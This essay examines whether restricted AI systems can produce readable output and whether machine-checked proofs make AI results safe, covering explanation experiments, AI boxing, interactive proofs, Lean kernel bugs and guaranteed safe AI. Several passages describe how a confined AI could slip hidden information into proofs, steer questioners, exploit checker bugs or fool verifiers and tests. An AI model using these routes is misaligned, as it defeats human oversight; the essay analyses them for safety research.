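Every measure also assumes some vocabulary, so it depends on what the reader knows. A proof is short if one may cite Mathlib without counting Mathlib's length, and the 223 lines of OpenAI's statements are easy only for someone who already knows the terms in them. In Aryal's study, a simple language model trained on Mathlib's text needs an average of 5.15 bits per token to encode Mathlib text it hasn't seen, and 7.00 bits for OpenAI's. Three quarters of the gap comes from names. Human research code needs 6.67 bits, but the parts written for inclusion in Mathlib need 5.15, the same as Mathlib. So the model mostly measures whether a text follows Mathlib's conventions. That is useful to people who know those conventions, but it isn't a property of the text alone.

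Builders could give a restricted system a fixed library and have it minimize length relative to that library, but they would still have to decide whose library to use. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess the same proof and found widespread disagreement on all of the study's four dimensions, so no single score could have matched all of the mathematicians' judgements.

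## Whether readable output requires a model of people

Builders who want readable output from a restricted AI system have to decide who its readers are, but the system itself may not need to know anything about them. A machine can make a shoe that fits a foot when given only the size. Whether readability can be reduced to something like a size depends on what readers do when they understand a text.

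### Understanding as something the reader can do

In the early 1990s the mathematician William Thurston objected, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, to the idea that mathematicians make progress by producing theorems. He measured their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't really want the list.

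Thurston's main example is the derivative of a function. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as what one sees under an ever stronger microscope. For the function *x*² at *x* = 3, all of these give 6, so a program that only needs the right value can use any of them. But a student may understand the speed at once and be baffled by the approximation. Thurston's list also includes, as number 37, a definition in terms of Lagrangian sections and flat connections, and he remarks that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

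Thurston attributes this variety to the separate faculties people use to think, including language, spatial sense, intuition and a sense of processes in time. For example, he reports that people tend to think better about shapes they imagine as large than about ones they imagine holding in their hands, which nobody could learn by studying proofs. He also observes that two specialists can often communicate the solution to an important problem in minutes, using gestures and drawings, while the paper runs 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. Formal text leaves out much of what specialists use to understand each other.

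Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article prompted Thurston's essay, call him a mathematician of extraordinary power in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* and warn that he should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. If they are right, even a great mathematician can have a poor model of his readers.

Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that anyone who wants to explain what it means to understand mathematics should describe the abilities that mathematical reasoning requires. According to Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, which is different from verifying its steps. Someone who has only checked every line of Strassen's scheme has not found a plan behind it.

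These philosophers have people in mind, but a machine could also have mathematical abilities or reconstruct a plan, so their accounts tie understanding less closely to human psychology than Thurston's does. They still tie it to a reader, because whether someone can recover the plan of a proof depends on which steps they can fill in and which ideas they already have. So it makes little sense to call a text readable without saying for whom. If people are going to use the output, the reader has to be a person, or something that resembles a person in the ways that matter.

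### Michie's criteria

If understanding is an ability, one can test for it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three criteria for machine learning that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. The weak criterion requires a system's predictions to improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to state what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that people who study this statement do better than people who study only the data.

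*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, concludes that AlphaGo meets only the weak criterion. FunSearch arguably meets the strong criterion, because it outputs programs that people can read. The mathematicians who used a symmetry in its code had learned something from it, but nobody compared them with mathematicians who had seen only the cap sets. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no comparison group either.

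Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London and his collaborators have run such comparisons using inductive logic programming, a method that looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples, given some background concepts. To make the ultra-strong criterion testable, *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defined a program's comprehensibility for a given population as the average accuracy with which members of that population can classify new cases after studying the program briefly and then putting it away (quoted in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations*, 2020). Because comprehensibility is defined for a population, the same program can be comprehensible to logicians but not to children.

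In the 2018 experiment, people couldn't reliably work out a concept about relations from examples alone, but they could apply the definition the program learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

### When explanations do harm

The next experiment showed that a correct explanation can leave people worse off. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses disguised so that participants could not simply use what they knew about it. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

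A program learned rules for winning the game that use the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. To win in three, the player first creates one pair, which the opponent has to block, and the two-move rule must then apply.

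All participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine others with the correct answers shown, and then answered 15 more. Half of them also saw the program's rules during practice, explained in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference for wins in one move. People who had seen them did better than those who had not on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but worse on wins in three moves (p = 0.005).

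Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation harms people if it has more parts than they can take in, and it doesn't help them if applying it is as much work as solving the problem directly. Written out in full, the rule for three-move wins has seven clauses. When participants had to describe their strategies, those recruited online rarely gave more than two clauses, and a group of students rarely gave more than four. Nobody fully described the three-move strategy.

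The window is a plausible idea, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers estimated its size from the same experiment they used to confirm it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The analysis of the students' performance covered only nine people and left out those whose first answers were unusually good or bad. Even so, the result for three-move wins suggests that a correct, explicit rule that a computer could easily follow may not be useful to people.

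### Explanations that language models wrote

In these experiments, people had turned the program's rules into explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models do this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The task was to find the faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven. A program learned this strategy, and DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote explanations of it. Those two models and o3-mini, which had written none, then graded the explanations.

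The graders preferred these explanations to the ones people had written for the earlier experiments. But some highly rated explanations of one step ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a serious mistake, so the researchers picked the final versions themselves.

They then tested 144 people on circuits, on an equivalent problem about blocked water pipes, and on searching an ordered list. Forty had learned alone, 62 had read the language models' explanations and 42 had read short ones by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. In an analysis that the researchers call exploratory, the 56 people who had done well on the first question benefited more from the experts' explanations of circuits than from the language models' or from having none. The experts' explanations kept to the central rule, while the language models' were more thorough.

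A language model is trained on many explanations that people wrote for each other, so it must have some model of readers. In this study, that wasn't enough for its explanations to help people. Current models may explain better than those of early 2025, but the finding about the AI graders still matters, because a developer who relied on them would have chosen the explanations that didn't help. A model of people therefore doesn't guarantee readable output, and another AI system's ratings can't replace a test on people.

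### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The experiments suggest that readability depends on facts about people, such as how many clauses they can hold in mind. A restricted system might still produce readable output without knowing those facts if it came to think in the same concepts as people. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason to expect shared concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. For most physical systems, very little information about the details matters at a distance. The molecules in a balloon move in very complicated ways, but someone who wants to know whether the balloon will burst needs only a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Wentworth conjectures that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would settle on roughly the same ones.

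*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks get better at more tasks, their internal representations converge, because they are all modelling the same world. One test used captioned pictures and measured the overlap between the pictures a vision model found most alike and the captions a language model found most alike. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot or a little.

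People took the pictures and wrote the captions, so the two kinds of network may agree because they both learned from people. AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it was trained without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) shows that simple statistical models can read many concepts that chess players use, such as the balance of material, from the network's internal numbers. This is good evidence that a self-taught system can come to represent concepts that people also find useful, although a concept can be present in a network's numbers without much affecting its decisions.

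Other results count against convergence. KataGo, which also learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any person but could not reliably tell when a large group of stones was safe, as ordinary players can. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters only the small fraction of concepts that passed their filters. Wentworth's argument about distance in the physical world doesn't obviously apply to mathematics, where a system can choose among endlessly many valid definitions.

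Convergence therefore seems likely for basic concepts and doubtful for advanced ones. This limits how much convergence can help, because people need explanations most where the system has gone beyond what they know. Even if the system used all the same concepts as people, it would have no information about which ones a particular reader already has.

### The case for keeping human models out

A system could learn about its readers, but *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by the safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, explains why that might be dangerous. They distinguish what people want from the procedures people use to judge whether they have it, such as looking at a design and approving it. A model of people captures these procedures. A system that optimizes for approval will produce designs that are partly good and partly just suited to being approved. People can't easily tell how much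 of each they have, because they use the same procedures to find out.

In the essay's example of a city's transit system, suppose that half of the machine's designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the machine has learned what the inspectors overlook, so that they approve 90% of its bad designs too, only half of the approved designs are good, the same share as before inspection.

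Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. If a student has studied the subject, their mark reflects what they know, but if they have practised only on past papers, it mainly reflects how well they pass exams.

Keeping human models out doesn't remove the problem entirely. If inspectors reject a design, the builders will change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system that uses a human model is under constant pressure to please the inspectors.

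They also expect the worst accidents to involve models of people. If a programming error reversed a system's goal, it would be better for that goal to concern puzzles than human preferences. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 on people's ratings and a bug reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

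A good model of human psychology would help a system hide its activities as well as manipulate people. If a system has accurately learned what people care about, outsiders could try to control it by threatening those things. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention two risks that are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of people might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might end up containing parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make the second risk only slightly more likely.

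The argument about inspection applies directly to readable output, because reading an explanation and finding it convincing is a form of inspection. OpenAI's sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that a verifier accepted. The argument is weaker for a formal proof, because a kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how well the system knows its readers. Even a system that understood mathematicians perfectly couldn't get Lean to accept a false theorem, but it could mislead them about why a theorem is true or give them a definition that looks right and isn't. Nobody can write down everything that matters about a transit system or a chip, so checking those designs depends much more on people's judgement.

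### The case for allowing them

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models is hard. People would have to turn everything they want into tasks that can be stated without reference to people, and it isn't obvious how solving such tasks would lead to a better future. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs, so developers who avoid it could fall behind. Some critics go further and argue that there is an inherent trade-off, because a system needs a great deal of information to pick out the behaviour people want from everything it could do, and a system with that much information already understands people well.

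Information about people can also enter a system unnoticed. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. A theorem prover that works with Mathlib learns which concepts mathematicians have found worth naming, and AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, which people invented. So builders can reduce the information a system has about people but probably can't eliminate it.

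Another objection is that judging how a system reasons teaches it about people. People can train a system by judging only its results, as AlphaZero's builders did when they rewarded it for winning. But they may also want to judge its reasoning, for example by rejecting arguments they can't follow. Those judgements contain a lot of information about how people think, which the system will learn. If the overseers withhold them to prevent this, the system has to discover its own way of reasoning, which may be alien to them and go wrong in ways they don't expect. This matters most in subjects like physics, where results alone reveal little about people. A system that writes advertisements has to model people anyway, so judging its reasoning would teach it little more about them.

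Defenders of restricted systems reply that a system that knows nothing about people is easier to oversee in another way. Overseers can treat any reasoning about people as a warning sign in a system that is supposed to think only about physics. If the system has to model its readers, overseers need to distinguish honest explanation from attempted manipulation, and the two may look much the same in the system's internal workings. This argument works only if overseers can tell what a neural network is reasoning about, which nobody can yet do reliably.

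Neither side has shown that its risk is smaller. The advantage of a restricted system probably shrinks as systems become more capable. A very capable system that had goals and wanted resources would have reason to learn about the people around it, even if its builders had withheld that information.

### Four routes to readable output

Builders can try to get readable output in four ways, which put very different amounts of information about people into the system.

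| Route | What the system learns about people | Evidence that people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed measure, such as length | Almost nothing beyond the measure and the library it assumes | Weak: few tests on readers |
| A machine reader | Whatever the machine reader has in common with people | One main experiment, on school mathematics |
| Human feedback in training | What the people giving feedback approve of | Direct, but the readers are no longer independent judges |
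| People learn to read the output | Nothing | Partial success in chess, Go and mathematics |

Even a fixed measure can contain a fact about people. Ai and colleagues mention an early program that learned chess endgame strategies and limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on a famous estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. A system could hardly use such a number to deceive anyone, but a single number can't help readers much either, since the right limit differed even between the two groups who played the Island Game.

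A system trained against a machine reader can indirectly pick up human habits and weaknesses if that reader learned from human text. If the reader didn't, the system stays ignorant of people, but there is little reason to expect that people will be able to read what it writes. So far, the evidence that this training works for human readers comes from models that had learned from people.

Human feedback provides the most relevant information for making output readable, but it also compromises the independence of human inspection the most. Developers could reserve some readers for judging and exclude them from training. This would show whether the system had only learned its trainers' quirks, but not whether it had learned weaknesses that all readers share.

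On the last route, people adapt to the system's output, and the system needs no model of people. Heule and Scheucher did this when they worked out why their solver was discarding conditions, and grandmasters did it with AlphaZero's moves. The process is slow and sometimes fails, as it has for the chess endgames that take hundreds of moves to win.

People can understand such results faster by using a second AI system as an interpreter. A system restricted from learning about people finds the result, and an ordinary language model, whose training covers a lot about people, explains it. Kim and Lee also use separate models for solving and writing, although their solver wasn't restricted. The interpreter can still mislead readers, so they have to check its explanation against the original result. But the restricted system wouldn't have learned how to make a bad result look good, as long as nobody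 trains it on how well readers receive the explanations. That training would teach it about the readers.

Readable output requires a model of its readers, but that model can come from the system's builders, from a second system or from the readers themselves, who know what they don't understand.

### What a system without a human model cannot do

An interpreter can only explain what the restricted system has produced, and some of what people want from a result has to be there before the interpreter receives it.

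The restricted system has no way to judge what to emphasize for a human reader. Thurston describes reading a paper in his own field by looking for the ideas between the lines and skipping the details that fill them in. An author helps by giving a page to the surprising step and a clause to the routine one. Gauss's sphere-packing proof lacked this emphasis. Gauss had learned from human text, so ignorance of people can't have been the reason, but a system that knew nothing about mathematicians would have no basis for doing better. It could mark the steps that were hardest for it to find, but those may be easy for people, and steps it found easily may be hard for them.

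A system without a model of people also can't teach the way a good teacher does. The people who got worse at three-move wins might have coped if they had first mastered the two-move rule and then learned the longer one in pieces. Ai and colleagues suggest trying this next. A fixed curriculum could do some of this. But a good teacher would also have noticed why one grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn sacrifice and chosen the next example to correct his mistake. That requires a model of what the pupil believes.

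The most serious drawback of a system that doesn't model people is that it may miss needs nobody has stated. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that explicit specifications nearly always leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people. Suppose a city asks for the transit system with the shortest average journey. A planner would know without being told that passengers must be able to find the exits, that some of them use wheelchairs, and that nobody wants to change trains five times to save a minute. A system with no model of people would have only the specification to work from. Its design might be easy to read and match the city's request exactly, but inspectors would have to notice what was missing.

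## Whether a checked result is safe to use when nobody understands it

Even without a readable account of a result, people can decide to use it because a checker has accepted it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for the safest way to do this in an imaginary dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI system that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that such a system would be safe.

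### The provability oracle

Bob objects that the safety of such a system depends on its builders' ability to give it only the goal of answering questions. Alice proposes putting the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, running it inside several layers of simulation, telling it nothing about people and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob finds a gap in each restriction. The system might deduce a great deal about people from its own code. Even if it only has to choose the better of two policies, it can choose the one that leads to a hostile AI.

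In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the system tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. The proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

The design seems safe because the system has almost no influence on its output. Whether the theorem has a proof was settled before anyone switched the system on, so people who see a 1 learn only the true answer to a question they chose. Nobody sees the proof, so it can't mislead anyone.

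Bob now complains that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need. If they had always had Alice's box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

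Alice then proposes that the system suggest theorems too, such as the outline of a safe AI design with a proof about it. Bob thinks this brings the danger back, because the design might contain a trick that lets the system take over. The proof could be valid, but the system would have chosen what the theorem covers and leaves out.

Alice's example happened in November 2026, but without the box. The single bit would only have confirmed what most mathematicians already believed, while Alpöge's code also contains ideas that they are now extracting.

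### Interactive proofs with an untrusted system

A confined AI system would be more useful if it could release designs that each come with a proof that they meet a specification. But if a million designs meet the specification, the system's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information that nobody asked for.

A later proposal removes this freedom by asking for the shortest valid design, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so that only one answer is acceptable. People can find it by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether any valid design is shorter than 1,000 bits. About ten such questions, with different lengths, tell them the exact length. They then ask whether a valid design of that length begins with 0, and continue one bit at a time.

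The system can prove a "yes" by showing the verifier an example. A "no" means that no such design exists, and an ordinary proof of that could be as long as a SAT solver's refutation. The proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, which have the same two roles as the prover–verifier game. The verifier asks a series of questions that depend on random choices it keeps hidden.

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a prover claims they have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover always knows. If they are the same, the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

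Computer scientists have proved that a verifier of this type can check answers to any problem a computer could solve with limited memory, however long the computation took. In principle this includes perfect play in many board games, where people can now judge a machine's play only by its win rate. It isn't clear how much extra work the prover would have to do.

The system can still refuse to answer. It could withhold some proofs to change which questions people ask, and so steer them towards a plan it prefers. The proposal's author considers this potentially fatal. People could stop using a system that fails on questions it should be able to solve, or commit in advance to which question they will ask after each answer. They would also have to release every answer after the same delay, so that the system can't send signals through its timing. Even then, they can only ask questions that they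 can state mathematically. The author would like designs for molecular machines but doesn't know whether anyone can specify them.

### When the checker is wrong

Mathematicians who use Lean take far fewer precautions than Alice and rely mainly on Lean's kernel. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) points out that an AI system might exploit bugs anywhere in Lean, including ones that the usual second check can't catch.

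Disagreement between two independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a Lean presentation from June 2026. But two kernels can also accept the same false proof, as happened a month later.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda.

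Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in a postmortem that the kernel had failed to make a necessary check. The forum user skybrian quotes him at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Nanoda did make that check, but its older version had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

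De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as a safeguard, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the bug also got past comparator, the tool that matches a proof to its intended statement. The organisation behind Lean promised to invest in more checkers and testing.

Six days before Kumar's bug became public, Lean's notes of 22 July reported the repair of another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes of 21 August describe further changes that make the kernel reject more suspicious definitions. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed checking by relying on a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem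 that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the developers have fixed this flaw. Other proof assistants have similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, for example, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle.

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false proof only once in a million. This calculation assumes that false proofs arise by accident, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may in effect be searching for errors, as the attackers of KataGo were. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that his model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

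The risk is small for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which many people checked with several kernels after these repairs. It is larger when a company checks thousands of AI-written proofs a day with a single kernel and nobody looks at them again.

### Properties the theorem doesn't mention

Even a perfect kernel would confirm only the formal statement, which may not capture what its author meant. Even if it does, it may leave out something that matters. In April 2026, a Hacker News discussion started by bumbledraven (2026) concerned two bugs in a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. Neither bug contradicted the proof. One let an attacker disable the program, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct.

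Physical devices have many more properties that a specification can leave out. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He tested each candidate on a real chip with reconfigurable cells instead of simulating it (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The algorithm kept the designs that came closest to separating the tones and varied them. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), after thousands of generations it had a circuit that could do this without a clock or any external components.

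The circuit fitted into a 10-by-10 block of cells. Some of those cells seemed useless because no path connected them to the part that produced the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. According to a reader's comment on Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012), Thompson's paper explains that the cells may influence each other electromagnetically or through the power supply. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes another of Thompson's circuits, which could tell the words "go" and "stop" apart, though Thompson didn't know how it worked.

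An engineer who treated the tone circuit as a network of logic gates could have proved that the unconnected cells make no difference. A kernel would have accepted the proof, but the conclusion would have been false for the chip, because the network of gates leaves out the physics that the circuit used. Thompson's measurements included that physics, but his score didn't test whether the circuit would work on another chip or in conditions it hadn't been run in.

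### What else the output carries and what people do with it

Even when a theorem covers everything its users need, the text of the proof or design can contain more than the theorem covers. A program may include instructions that its specification doesn't forbid, and the author of a long proof makes millions of free choices that could encode other information. People can limit this extra content by exporting only the data a checker needs, or by discarding the proof after the check. A restricted AI system can do less with these free choices if it has learned less about people, although it always learns something about them.

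Correct results can also be harmful. Anyone can confirm that an attack on a software vulnerability works by running it. Cole's factors harmed nobody, but the factors of a large number that somebody uses as an encryption key would expose that person's messages, and the same multiplication checks both results. People therefore have to decide which questions to ask a system and who should see the answers. To do that, they need to understand an answer's consequences, but not its proof.

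### What testing can establish

The usual alternative to a proof is testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that powerful AI systems are safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. This doesn't establish that the car fails less than once in a million miles, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. Any estimate from the test also stops being valid if other drivers begin to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars.

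Testing is even less reliable when a system can recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then, because the test cannot serve as an independent audit. A proof has none of these weaknesses because it covers every case its model allows, including those an adversary would choose.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%. This supports their claim that testing isn't enough. But engineers made bridges safer by understanding them, so the example is weaker evidence for relying on proofs that nobody understands.

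### The case that checking is enough

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the strongest claim for checking in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that people can use the output of an AI system they neither trust nor understand, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. A checker for one proof language, Metamath, needs only about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specification.

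Their plan starts with AI systems discovering useful algorithms, as they do now. The systems then turn these into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Finally, an international standard requires powerful hardware to reject code without such a proof. A graphics chip would run only certified AI programs, and a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences with a proof of safety. An attacker who wanted to release a virus would then have to get past a check at every stage. Omohundro has since said that the first version would probably turn existing rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, into a form that machines can check.

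Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer, since computers have finitely many states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. In practice, though, people know only that nobody has found a proof. A true statement about a finite system may have only proofs that are too long to produce, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence of danger than they suggest.

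Writing the code and writing the proofs were expected to be the hardest steps. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, so the remaining difficulties are mostly in the specification and in how the mathematics connects to the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, deal with that connection explicitly. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, comes with three components:

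- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Under the proposal, the AI system itself can remain a black box. But people have to be able to trust the world model, which describes the world the system acts in, and ideally that means understanding it.

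World models range from simulators that are themselves black boxes to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Engineers already write good models for aircraft controllers. Economies and ecosystems are much harder to model, and many models would also have to include people. Since nobody can predict people accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them.

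Physics alone can't settle some of the most important questions, such as whether a molecule is toxic. The answer depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation. If a DNA synthesis machine ran only when given a proof of safety, that proof would therefore depend on biologists' data as well as mathematics.

Specifications also vary widely in difficulty. It is routine to specify that a robot must not collide with anything, but much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a neural network.

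One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for errors in the model. Suppose the model has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for 100 steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least about 90%. For 5,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls below 1%, so guaranteeing long-term safety this way requires an extremely accurate model.

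They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so such a picture must be possible. But it may exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and they admit there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The verifier also has to cover every plan that could work, while an attacker needs only one.

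### Critics and the current state of the programme

Doubts about provable safety are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any AI design with a proof of safety would need far too much computing power to build. He also warned that a proof based on current physics might no longer apply when theories of physics change.

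*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed, sound verification system can certify every individual case, because some cases contain more information than the system can describe. More computing power doesn't remove this limit. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar claim. Tegmark and Omohundro would refuse to run anything without a proof. These limits don't refute their position, but they mean that some safe and useful programs would never run under it.

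*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that when programs translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Verifying a plan against them can therefore give false assurance. Monitoring an agent while it acts is the only approach already used in commercial products, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

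*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but notes that turning what a neural network has learned into verified code would lose whatever the AI system can't write down. A physicist, for example, can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognize their mother.

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded the most ambitious attempt, a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple directed. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had stopped selecting a team for one part of the programme and had widened the part that develops verification tools beyond its focus on controlling physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit with which groups of AI agents can produce formally verified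 software and other artifacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity and that Dalrymple is now its technical adviser.

Dalrymple no longer expects guarantees in time. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted him as saying the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thinks the next best thing is to control and limit the damage. ARIA's change of direction suggests the same judgement, since software can be specified far more precisely than the physical world.

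### Uses for which checking is enough

Checking is enough when people rely only on what the checked statement says, they understand that statement, and a mistake would be noticed and fixed before it did serious harm. Pure mathematics meets these conditions best. A mathematician who uses the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in another proof relies only on what it states. If someone found a bug in the proof checker's kernel, others could repeat the check and, if it failed, withdraw the results that depended on the proof.

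For some practical problems, a check is almost enough to make a result safe to use. An airline that wants the cheapest schedule meeting a list of rules can accept one from a machine it doesn't understand, if a simple program confirms that the schedule obeys the rules and a certificate shows that no cheaper one exists. The airline still has to notice if the rules allow a schedule that exhausts its crews. People can even change such a result without understanding it if they repeat the check, as Sernau's team did with the Riemann proof.

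When wrongly accepting a result could cause irreversible harm, as with a machine that makes DNA, people need several independently written checkers and other safeguards that don't depend on any proof. They should also hesitate to let the system choose which theorems to prove. For an AI system that acts freely among people, nobody has a statement worth proving.

Engineers can state exactly what a chip's division circuit should compute, so they can rely on a checked proof that the design is correct for every input without following the proof themselves. Attempting such a proof would have exposed the Pentium division bug, which testing missed. But engineers still have to test the finished chip for heat, interference and wear, and somebody has to understand the design well enough to know which tests to run.
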